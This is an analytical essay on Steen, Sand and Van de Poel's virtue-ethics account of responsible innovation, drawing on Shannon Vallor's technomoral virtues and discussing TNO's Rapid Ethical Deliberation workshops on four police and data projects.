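# Marc Steen, Martin Sand and Ibo van de Poel on virtue ethics for responsible innovation

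## Responsible innovation, virtue ethics and Shannon Vallor's technomoral virtues

In *Virtue Ethics for Responsible Innovation* (2021), Steen, Sand and Van de Poel argue that people who work on responsible innovation need to cultivate certain character traits. Some of these, such as justice and humility, make people careful about the effects of their work, while others, such as courage and curiosity, help them make something new. The two groups can conflict, and the authors look to practical wisdom, the ability to judge what to do all things considered, to balance them. Marc Steen is a researcher at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, and Martin Sand and Ibo van de Poel are philosophers at Delft University of Technology.

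Steen, Sand and Van de Poel combine responsible innovation, a recent idea from European research policy, with virtue ethics, a moral theory that goes back to Aristotle. They also draw on the American philosopher Shannon Vallor, who had already applied virtue ethics to new technologies.

### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing research and innovation through anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible research and innovation*, traced the name back about a decade. The approach became more influential when the European Union made it a theme throughout Horizon 2020, its research funding programme for 2014 to 2020.

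Steen and colleagues quote a definition of responsible innovation by René von Schomberg, an official in the European Commission's research directorate. In *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (2013), von Schomberg called it "a transparent, interactive process by which societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive" about whether the innovation process and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. In the interview *Responsible Innovation* (2020), von Schomberg said more simply that innovation should aim for objectives that society finds desirable.

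Von Schomberg wrote about a gap in public oversight. Regulators check a product's safety, quality and efficacy before it reaches the market, but there is no comparable procedure for judging whether the product does any good. That is left to the market, and governments justify their research budgets with forecasts of growth and jobs. He preferred the approach of the Lund Declaration of 2009, which called on Europe to direct research at "grand challenges" such as global warming, ageing societies and pandemics. He took his standard for good outcomes from the Treaty on European Union, with its commitments to sustainable development, social justice and quality of life.

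Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out the four dimensions in a framework of 2013. Cases from von Schomberg's chapter can illustrate them:

- Anticipation means assessing early what a project may cause, including effects that nobody wants. The authorities who planned compulsory smart energy meters had to drop the compulsion once it became clear that burglars could use the readings to tell whether anyone was at home.
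- Inclusion means involving the people who have a stake in the outcome. Monsanto put genetically modified soya on the European market in the mid-1990s while environmental groups felt they had little say, and those groups rejected the first shipment outright when it reached Rotterdam in 1996.
- Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions. Technicians expected biometric passports to fail once in many millions of readings, and in practice one passport in five did not read correctly.
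- Responsiveness means changing course in the light of what one learns. The European Parliament approved airport body scanners in 2011 only on condition that passengers could refuse them and that the machines stored no images.

Such failures can be expensive. The Dutch government spent 300 million euros over fifteen years on an electronic patient record system, and the senate voted it down in 2011 because nobody had resolved the privacy questions in time. Because such failures also seldom have a single culprit, von Schomberg concluded that an ethics of individual intentions, or of the consequences of individual acts, does not suit innovation. He also had doubts about basing policy on an idea of the good life, because modern societies contain communities with competing ideas of it and because he thought Aristotle's version was hard to combine with a system of rights.

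Both points count against bringing in virtue ethics, which concerns the character of individuals and aims at a good life. Steen and colleagues answer the point about individuals by arguing that it makes sense to ask a person, but not an innovation system, to be more inclusive. They do not address the doubt about the good life. They also focus on individuals for a practical reason. They want to help responsible innovation move from government into business, where people already think in terms of personal agency. The literature review *Responsible Design Thinking for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes the same move from policy into business ethics and cites their paper as part of it.

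### Virtue ethics and the doctrine of the mean

Consequentialist theories judge an act by its results. Utilitarianism, the best-known of them, recommends whatever produces the most happiness for everyone affected. Deontological theories judge an act by the duties or rules it keeps or breaks. Virtue ethics focuses on the person who acts and on what someone of good character would do.

Suppose an engineer discovers that a product works badly for some of its users, but the manager would rather not hear about it. A consequentialist would compare the likely effects of speaking up and keeping quiet. A deontologist would ask what the engineer owes to the employer and the public. A virtue ethicist would ask what honesty and courage require here, and would add that keeping quiet often enough shapes the engineer's character.

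A virtue is a settled disposition to think, feel and act well, which a person acquires through practice. According to Steen and colleagues, someone trying to become courageous has to make an effort at first, feels awkward, and does not always succeed. With experience, the person's thoughts, feelings and actions align, and courage becomes almost a habit. Learners can also study and imitate exemplars, people whose conduct they admire. Steen and colleagues compare virtue ethics to a map, which helps people find their own way, rather than a road sign, which points in one direction.

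The aim of this practice is flourishing, which Aristotle called *eudaimonia*. Steen and colleagues use the word to cover both a person's own life going well and a society in which everyone has the chance to flourish. They deny that virtue ethics is egoistic. Aristotle thought of human beings as social animals, and in his view the virtues benefit the community as well as the person who has them.

Aristotle also held that a virtue lies between a vice of too little and a vice of too much, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Philosophers call this the doctrine of the mean, though the name can mislead, because the mean is rarely halfway and differs from one person to another. Steen and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a person being attacked in the street. A frail bystander would be reckless to step in, and the courageous thing is to stay out of the fight and phone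 the emergency number. An athletic bystander, who is able to do more, would be a coward to stay out of it.

Rosalind Hursthouse, a prominent defender of virtue ethics, attacked the doctrine of the mean in 1980. Steen and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether each virtue has exactly two opposing vices, but assume for the sake of argument that the doctrine is roughly right. Even then, as Aristotle recognised, people who know that a mean exists still have to find it, which is why practical wisdom is important in the 2021 paper.

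### Vallor's technomoral virtues

Shannon Vallor was teaching at Santa Clara University in California when she wrote *Technology and the Virtues* (2016). In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2022), she recalled that the literature she was reading at the time on robots, artificial intelligence and genetic modification drew almost entirely on rule-based or utilitarian ethics. She thought both approaches had trouble with the subject for the same reason.

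In the introduction to her book, "Envisioning the good life in the 21st century and beyond", Vallor (2016) uses the term "acute technosocial opacity" for the difficulty of foreseeing how new technologies will change society. Guessing which devices will exist is much easier than guessing what people will do with them and how habits and institutions will change as a result. Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their pupils' children would meet roughly the same moral situations as their pupils. People today cannot assume this, and Vallor thinks that a moral principle loses its influence on people who cannot picture the life it is supposed to improve.

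Her example of a rule-based theory is Immanuel Kant's, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. This works well enough for lying, because anyone can imagine a world in which people lie whenever it saves them trouble, and can see what is wrong with it. But to decide whether to will a world of constant surveillance, one would have to know who controls the recordings, who can see them and what they do with them, and nobody knows these things in advance.

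Utilitarians need forecasts even more directly, because they have to estimate how much happiness each option will bring. Vallor considers this estimate impossible because there are too many possible paths, the technologies interact, and the effects depend on the combined choices of a great many people. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might prevent a planetary disaster or cause one, and no one can give reliable odds. John Stuart Mill, one of the founders of utilitarianism, relied on centuries of human experience about what makes people happy, but that experience comes from a world that technology is now changing.

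The argument works best for large choices about which technologies to adopt. It is weaker for everyday professional duties, many of which require no forecast. An engineer can know that it is wrong to falsify a safety test without predicting how technology will develop. Opacity is also a problem for virtue ethics, since people need to understand a situation before they can tell how to act honestly or with care. Vallor grants that no ethical theory can remove the uncertainty. She offers the virtues as a way of coping with it and compares them to a blind man's cane.

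She calls them technomoral virtues, and describes them as existing moral capacities in a new alignment. There are twelve.

| Virtue | What Vallor means by it, in brief |
|---|---|
| Honesty | Respect for truth, and skill in showing that respect when using technology |
| Self-control | Choosing, and ideally wanting, the things that most help people to flourish |
| Humility | Knowing how little we understand and control, and giving up the faith that technology always brings mastery |
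| Justice | Seeking a fair spread of benefits and risks, with concern for people's rights, dignity and welfare |
| Courage | Intelligent fear and hope about what new technologies may bring |
| Empathy | Openness to being moved by other people's feelings to help them |
| Care | Readiness and skill in meeting other people's needs oneself |
| Civility | Deliberating and working with fellow citizens, across borders too, for shared goods |
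| Flexibility | Adjusting what one does, believes and feels when conditions are new or unstable |
| Perspective | Seeing a moral question as part of a larger whole |
| Magnanimity | Moral ambition and leadership, without pettiness |
| Technomoral wisdom | Bringing the other eleven together in good judgement |

People acquire these virtues through moral self-cultivation, and Vallor finds seven elements of it in the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions. It starts with habituation, in which a person repeats right or nearly right actions until they stop being unpleasant. The person also has to understand what they owe to others in particular relationships, for example as a colleague or parent. They must regularly examine where their conduct falls short, and at some stage take charge of their own improvement because they want to be better. They also need to notice the morally important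 facts of a situation and choose suitable means to a good end. The last element, which Vallor considers the hardest to learn, is extending moral concern to the right beings and to the right degree.

Vallor admits to a "bootstrapping problem", which is that the world needs technomoral wisdom soon, but the people who would have to spread it don't have enough of it. Her solution is gradual. Moral education leads people to design somewhat better technologies, which encourage better habits, and people with better habits then design still better technologies.

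Designers are essential to Vallor's plan, but Steen and colleagues read her list of virtues as addressed mainly to citizens, users and customers. They borrow many of her virtues and definitions for their own list of practitioner virtues, which researchers, designers and developers need. User virtues are those that a technology helps or hinders in its users.

### Vallor's critics

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews admired Vallor's book but found its list of virtues rather loose. Honesty and courage each deal with a particular kind of good or danger, whereas an Aristotelian might say that flexibility and perspective are part of every virtue. The reviewer suggested adding discretion in sharing information and the resolve to keep one's moral bearings among people with very different views.

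The reviewer mainly objected to Vallor's hope for a global ethic. People learn virtue from exemplars whom their community recognises and trusts, and industrialisation and modern communications have been breaking up such communities for a century. The reviewer thought a shared moral vocabulary, or perhaps a shared ethic within some global subculture, was a more realistic goal. This is less of a problem for Steen and colleagues because they write for a set of professions, whose members might well agree on whom to admire. But a profession can agree on its virtues while the public it works for does not, in which case von Schomberg's doubt about the good life still applies.

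Curzer (2018), in *Yesterday's virtue ethicists meet tomorrow's high tech*, responded to one of Vallor's challenges by listing eight ways technology obliges us to transform the virtues, and added four further difficulties for virtue ethics. He also pointed out that Aristotle's mean is quite different from the Confucian mean and the Buddhist Middle Way, and questioned whether her twelve virtues have any special tie to modern technology. Vallor largely accepted the point about the mean, saying she was looking for resemblances between the traditions and had never claimed they were equivalent. She did not concede the other point, arguing that a virtue can be especially necessary now even if people needed it just as much in the past.

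Don Howard, another philosopher in the same exchange, wanted to extend her theory to civic virtues, which keep a community working well. He meant the communities that make, sell, buy and regulate technology. A prominent one of these virtues is "Socratism", his term for the habit of regularly questioning what the community is doing and what for. Vallor welcomed the proposal. Howard's extension brings her theory closer to the work of a project team, and Socratism looks much like reflexivity practised by a group.

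### What the three authors brought

Steen trained as an industrial design engineer, and according to TNO's profile page *Marc Steen* he often draws on virtue ethics in his projects. In a 2013 article he discussed virtue ethics in connection with participatory design, in which future users help to design the product. He covered cooperation, curiosity, creativity, empowerment and reflexivity, and defined them in ways that suit group work. Creativity, for example, is something that people do jointly, and empowerment includes a designer's willingness to share power with prospective users. Steen and his co-authors reused several of these definitions in 2021.

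Sand had already defended the focus on individuals in *The Virtues and Vices of Innovators* (2018). Some scholars argue that innovators control and foresee so little that we should reform structures instead of holding individuals responsible. Sand replied that structural reform itself presupposes people who respond to reasons. He also argued that creativity and eagerness are good traits for dealing with an opaque process, and that responsibility can restrain innovators but also support their integrity and happiness. His two examples were Steve Jobs and Mary Shelley's Victor Frankenstein.

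Van de Poel and Sand wrote in 2018 about what it means to call an innovator responsible. Blaming people for a failed product can make them less willing to look for its defects, so responsibility for the past can interfere with responsibility for the future. Van de Poel and Sand therefore distinguished several senses of responsibility, including blame, legal liability, accountability and responsibility as a virtue. They thought accountability, responsibility as a virtue and a willingness to take on unassigned responsibility mattered most for responsible innovation.

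## The theoretical argument of the 2021 paper

The term "responsible innovation" seems to combine two opposites. Steen and colleagues associate responsibility with care, caution and slowness, and innovation with speed, risk-taking and presumptuousness. They cite Facebook's early slogan, "Move fast and break things", as the opposite of responsibility. They mainly ask whether virtue ethics can help people be both responsible and innovative, and also which character traits such people need.

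They see the problem in famous innovators. Steve Jobs and Elon Musk have courage, creativity and dedication, but one can also accuse them of recklessness and obsession. The paper also cites a 2008 study by Zibarras, Port and Woods, in which people who rated themselves as innovative tended to be more arrogant and manipulative and less cautious. This correlation does not show that innovation requires bad character, and the paper gives counterexamples. Yvon Chouinard, the founder of the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, combined business with care for nature. Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding platform Kickstarter, wanted his company to strive for more than money.

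### Why the authors focus on individuals

Before applying virtue ethics, Steen, Sand and Van de Poel address von Schomberg's objection that an ethics of individuals does not suit innovation. Von Schomberg contrasts modern innovation with a flying ship that the priest Bartolomeu de Gusmão offered to the king of Portugal in the early eighteenth century. Gusmão warned that criminals could use it to flee the country, and the king gave him the exclusive right to develop it and threatened imitators with death. With so few people in control, it made sense to judge the invention by their intentions. Today many people contribute to a product, and its users can change its purpose, as surgeons did when they used Microsoft's Kinect gaming technology for keyhole operations. Any harm is usually an unintended side effect, and von Schomberg concludes that the responsibility is collective.

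Steen and colleagues reply that moral demands belong with people, not systems, because only people can respond to reasons and decide what to do. Those who partly control an innovation system can also change it. The authors also point out that responsible innovation itself aims to make people more willing to take responsibility, beyond what the law and their job descriptions require. They quote a European Commission expert group, which wrote in 2013 that "it is not the innovation itself that is responsible" and took the term to refer to whatever encourages people to act responsibly.

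These replies show that responsible innovation needs responsible individuals, but not that good individuals are enough. Von Schomberg could accept both replies and still insist on procedures that organise collective responsibility. Steen, Sand and Van de Poel would probably not object, since they want laws, policies and professional standards to complement virtue ethics.

They then give two arguments for choosing virtue ethics over its rivals. The first is that innovation is too complex for anyone to predict the effects of a single person's actions. Environmental ethics has a similar difficulty, because one person's emissions make almost no difference to the climate. Philosophers in that field, among them Dale Jamieson, have proposed virtue ethics as a more realistic guide for people with limited knowledge and power.

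The other argument is that innovators face normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the standards that apply. Even someone who could predict every effect of a new product might find that no regulation covers it and that people disagree about the relevant social norms. Vallor's concept of technosocial opacity includes both this uncertainty and the difficulty of forecasting.

Both arguments are more effective against the rivals than in favour of virtue ethics, because good judgement depends on experience. Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that young people can become good mathematicians but do not seem to become practically wise, since practical wisdom deals with particular cases, which take time to learn. Nobody has had that time with a new technology. An experienced developer may know a lot about how users and managers behave, much of which will carry over to the next product,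 but this knowledge will help least where the product is most unusual.

### The two lists of virtues

Steen and colleagues say their list differs from Vallor's because it is for practitioners rather than people in general. They name eight virtues for responsibility and eight for innovation, and connect a few others with practical wisdom.

| Group | Virtues also on Vallor's list | Virtues the authors add |
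|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Justice, perspective, humility, honesty, civility, compassion (covering Vallor's empathy and care) | Anticipation, inclusion |
| Innovation | Courage, self-control, flexibility | Dedication, vocation, curiosity, creativity, cooperation |
| Practical wisdom and related virtues | Wisdom, magnanimity | Generosity, empowerment |

Seven of Vallor's twelve virtues are in the responsibility group and only three are in the innovation group, so the authors add mostly to the latter. This fits the change of audience, since a citizen can live well with a technology without the dedication needed to finish developing one.

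Steen, Sand and Van de Poel adopt Vallor's definitions, in which justice concerns a fair distribution of benefits and risks, honesty concerns respect for truth, and courage concerns intelligent fear and hope. They also mention a definition from engineering ethics that treats honesty as forming justified beliefs, and another that treats courage as the right balance between fear and confidence. Confidence differs from hope in that it concerns oneself rather than the future in general.

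Steen, Sand and van de Poel take anticipation and inclusion from the four dimensions of responsible innovation, turning features of a good process into traits of a good person. As a personal virtue, inclusion also covers a concern for diversity in the project team. Among the virtues for innovation, dedication means continuing to work on a project despite difficulties, and vocation means seeing the work as worthwhile for oneself and for some greater good. Curiosity includes openness to other people's experiences, and cooperation includes both working with others and helping them work together.

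People can have too little or too much of these traits. Those who lack the responsibility virtues are careless, and those who overdo them become so cautious or small-minded that they hold up the project. Too little courage or dedication leads to half-hearted attempts, and too much leads to recklessness or stubbornness.

Steen, Sand and Van de Poel compiled the lists by looking for traits common to articles on virtue in business ethics, engineering ethics and responsible innovation, and to books about admired people, including Walter Isaacson's *The Innovators*. They do not describe a systematic search or any rule for deciding which traits to include, and they admit in a note that the list is probably incomplete and "might appear ad hoc". They consider this an advantage, because others can revise the list as the field changes. They also call it "synthetic-a-priori", which is puzzling because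 Kant used that term for knowledge that does not rest on experience, whereas they mean that their list is empirically informed. Because they chose people who are admirable "in the context of Responsible Innovation", their list will tend to confirm what the field already values.

Some virtues could also belong to the other group. Steen, Sand and Van de Poel put courage on the innovation side, but their examples of a developer's courage are speaking up about an injustice the product may cause, criticising the project on behalf of a group in society, and blowing the whistle. All of these serve responsibility. Perspective and flexibility are on opposite sides, although the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews had suggested that both may be features of every virtue. The lists are a useful reminder of what a project needs, but they are less reliable for dividing virtues into cautious and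 daring ones.

### From the mean to practical wisdom

According to the doctrine of the mean, caution and daring each have a right amount. Steen and colleagues give two reasons why finding the right amount of each does not solve the problem.

The doctrine deals with one virtue at a time, but someone working on a project has to combine several. Most situations call for only a few virtues, and the doctrine does not help with choosing them. Some virtues, such as inclusion and cooperation, combine easily, but Steen, Sand and Van de Poel mention two pairs that do not: caution and curiosity, and dedication and flexibility. Dedication and flexibility are both on the innovation side, so even people who set responsibility aside would face conflicts between virtues.

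The doctrine also does not specify where the mean is. Aristotle illustrated this problem with a comparison to medicine. If someone asks which medicines to take, it is true but useless to answer that they should take whatever the medical art prescribes.

The authors therefore turn to practical wisdom, which in Aristotle's account differs from the moral virtues in several ways. It is a virtue of the intellect. It concerns the good life in general, whereas a doctor's skill, for example, concerns health. And a person who exercises it properly cannot go wrong, so there is no such thing as too much of it. Steen and colleagues give it three tasks:

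- to judge which virtues a situation calls for
- to find the right mean for each of them
- to balance responsibility and innovation, all things considered.

They also say that practical wisdom in responsible innovation will direct people towards the field's four dimensions, collective goods and long-term goals such as sustainability. They associate it with magnanimity, generosity and empowerment, which remind people to contribute to a greater good. This makes practical wisdom more specific but less neutral, because most of these aims belong to the responsibility side. Steen, Sand and Van de Poel deny that they are setting responsible innovation against profit and say it can support long-term success. A manager who has to deliver a product this year may still suspect that practical wisdom, as they describe it, is biased towards responsibility.

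### Rachel, Ian and their colleagues

The paper illustrates the two groups with invented characters. Rachel is a physicist on a project to speed up the transition to sustainable energy. She wants different groups of people to be able to afford the results, looks for harmful side effects, and proposes round-table sessions where citizens can explain what they need. She is also compassionate towards her colleagues.

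Ian is a computer scientist working on guidelines to make government agencies' algorithms more transparent. He proposed the project himself, which took courage because it moved him from coding, where he was comfortable, into policy. He shows self-control by leaving out unnecessary features. He is curious about the views of colleagues from other backgrounds, though his dedication can overwhelm them.

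Rachel represents responsibility and Ian represents innovation, and neither has to choose between the two. Rachel would face a difficult choice if her round table revealed, a month before the funding ran out, that the new system would be useless to people in rented homes. She could delay the project and risk losing it, or deliver a system she knew was unfair. Her justice and compassion would make her notice the problem, but the vignette does not show how practical wisdom would resolve it.

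Steen, Sand and Van de Poel suggest ways to make such conflicts rarer. Nobody can exercise every virtue at once, so people can take turns, spread the virtues over time, or ask for help from outside the project. Rachel might express justice at the start of a meeting by describing possible harms, and civility later by proposing to involve stakeholders. Two other characters, Anne and Baz, work on reducing energy consumption. Anne is good at anticipating problems and Baz at imagining solutions. In Ian's project, courage and dedication are important at the beginning, and other team members contribute care and flexibility towards the end.

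Anne and Baz are the most convincing example, because their strengths come from different sides and each makes up for what the other lacks. Rachel's two virtues, by contrast, are both on the responsibility side. Ian's project is a riskier model, because a team that begins with courage and leaves care until later may already have made the important decisions by then. Von Schomberg quotes a Nokia manager who said that correcting a service typically costs a thousand times more once it is in operation than at the design stage. Care and anticipation therefore have to come early, even if they slow the project down.

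Dividing the virtues among team members is also hard to reconcile with the Aristotelian theory behind the idea. Aristotle accepted that people have different natural tendencies, so that one is naturally brave and another naturally self-controlled. But he thought that anyone with practical wisdom has all the virtues in the full sense. If Anne and Baz both had practical wisdom, as Steen, Sand and Van de Poel think everyone on a team should, neither would need the other to supply a missing virtue. They could answer that Anne and Baz are still learning, or that creativity is more like a talent than like Aristotle's moral virtues. Either answer would work, but both mean that real teams have to manage with people whose practical wisdom is incomplete.

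### Does practical wisdom resolve the tension?

Suppose a team releases a product early and it harms people. If practical wisdom cannot err, the team did not exercise it properly. If the product does well, the team may have been wise or lucky. The claim that practical wisdom balances responsibility and innovation can therefore have no counterexample, but only because a failure never counts as practical wisdom.

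Steen and colleagues partly recognize this problem in their note 7, where they write that Aristotle's account is mainly conceptual and offers no way to test whether practical wisdom works. Practical wisdom always leads to the right virtues in the right degree, but people can also act rightly without it. Observers see only what people do, so they cannot tell whether practical wisdom produced it. Steen and colleagues also say that their arguments do not explain how to acquire practical wisdom, beyond the general advice that people learn it by acting and making mistakes.

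A less demanding definition would help. *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that a virtuous adult may fail through ignorance, provided the ignorance is not culpable. This suits innovation better, since its effects are so hard to foresee. It also raises the useful question of what the members of a project team ought to have found out before they went ahead. But according to the same entry, nobody has yet published a detailed specification of the knowledge that practical wisdom involves, so the gap is in virtue ethics generally, not just in the 2021 paper.

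The theory also contains a circle. Aristotle held that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom or practically wise without being good, because bad character distorts people's view of what is worth aiming at. A beginner therefore has to develop both together, starting from natural tendencies and gaining experience. This is a plausible description of how people mature, but it isn't enough for a team that has to make a decision within days.

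Steen and colleagues call the demands of responsibility and innovation "seemingly incompatible", which suggests that a wise person would find them compatible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many virtue ethicists likewise argue that someone with practical wisdom will often see that two virtues do not really make opposing demands in a particular case. For example, honesty and kindness seem to conflict when the truth is painful, but hiding it from someone who needs to know is not kind. Some conflicts may not disappear in this way, however, and if some dilemmas have no solution, it would be a mistake for any theory to offer one. Rachel's choice between an unfair product and no product might be such a dilemma.

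So Steen, Sand and Van de Poel mostly name what would solve the tension, but they do rule out some shortcuts, such as always choosing the middle course or maximising one virtue and ignoring the rest. They also separate the question of which virtues matter in a situation from how much weight each should have.

Steen, Sand and van de Poel defend their approach by saying that virtue ethics is "not a panacea", and return to their comparison with a map. People can get lost with a map and can arrive without one by accident, but a map improves their chances. Similarly, they argue, virtuous innovators are more likely to produce something that benefits society. This is a sensible reply to anyone who expected a guarantee, but it is an empirical claim, and the paper offers no evidence for it. A map also helps only people who can work out where they are, and in virtue ethics that too requires practical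 wisdom.

### Does virtue ethics give enough guidance?

Critics have long made a similar complaint about virtue ethics as a whole, that it describes good people but gives no guidance on what to do. The philosopher Nevim Borçin calls this a continuous objection to the theory.

Hursthouse replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that every virtue and vice supplies a rule, such as "do what is honest" or "do not do what is uncharitable". She calls these "v-rules". The names of vices are especially helpful because there are so many of them. A developer who is tempted to skip a test can ask whether that would be lazy, irresponsible or short-sighted, and will often know the answer at once. Defenders of virtue ethics add that applying other theories takes judgement too. Many deontologists now accept that people cannot apply moral rules reliably unless they can recognise which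 features of a situation matter.

The reply works well when only one vice is in question, but it helps less with the tension in responsible innovation. The encyclopedia's list of vices to avoid includes being "incautious" and being "unenterprising", and an innovator who tries to avoid both still faces that tension. The point that deontologists also need judgement does not help much either, because professional rules can at least settle some cases in advance. For example, a rule against releasing a medical device before an independent safety test protects patients even from developers who have very little practical wisdom.

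### Creativity as a virtue of groups

Since innovation is mostly teamwork, some of these virtues may belong to teams as well as to their members. The 2021 paper treats creativity as something people do jointly, but attributes the virtue to individuals. In *Can Creativity Be a Collective Virtue?*, Astola, Bombaerts, Spahn and colleagues (2022) argue that a group can have it too. They divide creativity into three components (creative output, mastery and intrinsic motivation) and look for each in groups.

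Output is the easiest to show, because companies plainly produce new and useful things that no single employee could have made. Mastery is possible when people adjust to one another so well that together they reliably achieve what they could manage alone only by luck. One example in the paper is the film studio Pixar, where any employee can give a director notes on a film and the company encourages argument.

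Motivation is harder to attribute to a group, because a group does not obviously enjoy its work. Astola and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who argues that a jury can be fair-minded even if some jurors are not, provided those jurors go along with the fair-minded ones out of commitment to their role. Similarly, an employee who works only for the salary can support a culture that values creative work for its own sake.

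The argument depends on the assumption that groups can act and bear responsibility in their own right. Some philosophers reject this assumption, and Astola and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute. If the assumption is correct, Steen and colleagues need to adjust their first reply to von Schomberg. Moral demands would still apply only to agents, but those agents could include companies and project teams. *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue* (2022) develops a related proposal. When it is hard to establish whether a group is responsible for a particular outcome, one can ask whether the group has a responsible or irresponsible character.

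But collective creativity does not make innovation responsible. Astola and colleagues accept that creativity keeps its value as a virtue even in a torturer who invents new methods, and they attribute the evil to vices such as cruelty. They also recognise that an inclusive creative process may delay a product that people urgently need. A creative team would therefore need something like practical wisdom of its own to weigh speed against inclusion. Astola and colleagues think their approach would probably work for other virtues, but they examine only creativity.

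## Case reports: how Marc Steen uses virtue ethics in AI and data projects

People develop practical wisdom by practising it, so a project team needs occasions to think through its choices together. Steen and two colleagues at TNO designed a short workshop for this, called Rapid Ethical Deliberation (RED). Steen later applied the workshop's ethical perspectives to military drones and ChatGPT.

### Rapid Ethical Deliberation

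Steen, Neef and Schaap (2021) present RED in *A Method for Rapid Ethical Deliberation in Research and Innovation Projects*. They wanted a quick method because over the years they had gained the impression that researchers and designers find ethics vague and time-consuming, and expect it to hinder creativity. Existing methods were also demanding. Value Sensitive Design, for example, has three stages and requires stakeholder involvement, and Ethical Impact Assessment has several pages of questions for every stage. RED borrows from both but covers less. A team that finds it useful can organise a longer discussion afterwards.

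The method has four steps:

1. The intake takes about 30 minutes, several days before the workshop. One or two project members explain the project to one or two facilitators and learn how RED works. The project members are responsible for the content and the facilitators for the process.
2. The workshop takes about 60 minutes, ideally with the same people. The project members describe the problem they want to solve, walk through a possible solution in practical terms, and name the ethical issues they see. A list of values such as privacy and accountability can help them.
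3. Still in the workshop, the group discusses these issues from four perspectives: consequences, duties and rights, virtues, and relationships.
4. The project members end the workshop by saying what they have learned, what they still need to find out and what they will do next.

Steen and colleagues also recommend a separate meeting to reflect on how the workshop went.

The facilitators' questions about consequences cover good and bad effects, who will experience them, and possible side effects. Their questions about duties cover the organisation's obligations, the law and people's fundamental rights. The questions about relationships come from relational ethics, a group of approaches that focus on how people depend on and treat one another. A police system, for instance, might change how officers deal with citizens, or give one group more power over another.

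The virtue questions, in slightly shortened form, are:

- Which virtues are relevant for the people who would use this innovation? The facilitators can suggest classical virtues such as courage, professional ones such as watchfulness in a police officer, or Vallor's technomoral virtues.
- How can the innovation help or hinder these people in developing and expressing those virtues?
- How can it help them find the right mean for each virtue, and what training would they need?
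- How can it promote people's flourishing in society as a whole?

Designers can use the question about the mean to decide what information a system displays, when it appears and how easily a police officer can question it, even though they cannot make the officer brave or careful.

### Four police projects

Steen and colleagues tried RED on four TNO projects in public safety and police work. They looked for "aha" moments, when participants saw their project differently or had a creative or strategic idea.

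| Project | Perspectives that led to new insights | What the team planned to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' arrests of suspected paedophiles | Duties, virtues | Talk to the police about a better handover |
| Dashboard for emergency-room operators | Consequences, virtues, relationships | Explore how the system could encourage critical thinking |
| Automatic monitoring of neighbourhood watch groups | Duties, virtues | Ask the police which of their tasks this would belong to |
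| Risk assessment of young people drifting into crime | Consequences, duties, relationships | Ask the partners whether the aim is support or repression |

Virtues and duties each led to new insights in three projects, and consequences and relationships each did so in two. By this count, virtue ethics did as well as any other perspective. However, the count does not measure how much each insight mattered, and virtue ethics seems to have had a supporting role in two of the three projects where it led to new insights.

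The first project concerned citizens who track down suspected paedophiles online and arrange to meet them. Dutch law allows citizens to arrest someone they catch in the act, but they must hand the suspect over immediately and use no more force than necessary. In practice, these citizens can only call the police once the suspect has arrived, and the meeting often turns violent before an officer gets there. Comparing the duties of citizens and police led the team to its main idea, which was to let citizens plan the arrest with the police in advance. When discussing virtues, the team added that courage requires police officers to avoid passivity and citizens to avoid rashness. The team also suggested that the police could offer training for such arrests.

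In the neighbourhood watch project, the police were considering software that would scan residents' WhatsApp groups for signs of trouble before anyone called the police. Participants discussed the courage people need during incidents and the self-control officers and residents need on social media, where conversations escalate quickly. The team's next step, however, came from a question about duties. The police have a clear duty to answer emergency calls, but nobody could say whether early detection would count as law enforcement, investigation, assistance or prevention, each of which has its own mandate.

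Virtues led to no new insight in the fourth project. The team wanted to reuse parts of a tool for assessing whether someone is vulnerable to violent radicalisation, but found that its partners might disagree about whether the new tool should identify young people who need support or potential offenders to arrest. Asking how a tool can help its users act well is of limited use until people agree on what the tool is for.

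### The emergency-room dashboard

Virtue ethics contributed most to the dashboard project. In the minutes between an emergency call and police arriving, operators at a Real-Time Intelligence Centre search police databases and public sources such as social media. They interpret what they find and pass the relevant parts through the emergency room to the officers on their way. The police were exploring whether algorithms could do some of this work, for example by linking more data to a case. They hoped to make the work faster and more effective without introducing bias, such as ignoring other explanations of an incident or searching only some of the databases.

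When the team discussed consequences, they identified a risk that operators would follow the system's output unthinkingly. Operators would need to be more aware of their own biases and search habits. The team also concluded, from discussing relationships, that the officers must be able to trust the information and act on it.

When the participants turned to virtues, they concluded that operators have to be swift and decisive but also careful and thorough. The right balance between speed and care varies between a street fight, a case of domestic violence, a missing person and a traffic accident. A warning about a weapon in a street fight might be useless if it arrives two minutes late, but in a missing-person case the operator may have time to check whether a social media account belongs to the person.

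This is a small example of the tension between innovation and responsibility in Steen's paper with Sand and Van de Poel. It also shows what the virtue perspective can add to a cost-benefit comparison, which might lead a designer to look for the best general trade-off between speed and accuracy. The virtue questions drew attention to the operator, who has to find a different balance for each call.

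The team then thought the system could help operators divide their attention "wisely" between searching for information, interpreting it and communicating with the officers. They decided to explore how the system could promote critical thinking, perhaps by using psychology and research on human-computer interaction to design "information profiles" for different roles.

This idea is promising, but it is not yet a design. The system would need a way to identify which calls deserve more time, and dispatchers often know little about an incident at the start. Operators may also get less practice at dividing their attention if the system does it for them. To strengthen their judgement, a designer would have to leave some of these decisions to them, even where software could decide faster.

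### How much the four cases can show

Steen and colleagues concluded that RED had helped all four teams and that ethical deliberation can promote creativity. They based this on their own observations and participants' feedback. They had chosen projects they expected RED to help, run the workshops with colleagues who already trusted them, and decided what counted as an "aha" moment, although they had participants check the notes.

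There was no comparison group, and an hour with an interested outsider who asked good questions about the project without mentioning ethics might have produced just as many ideas. There was also no later measurement, so it is unknown whether the planned conversations with the police took place or changed anything.

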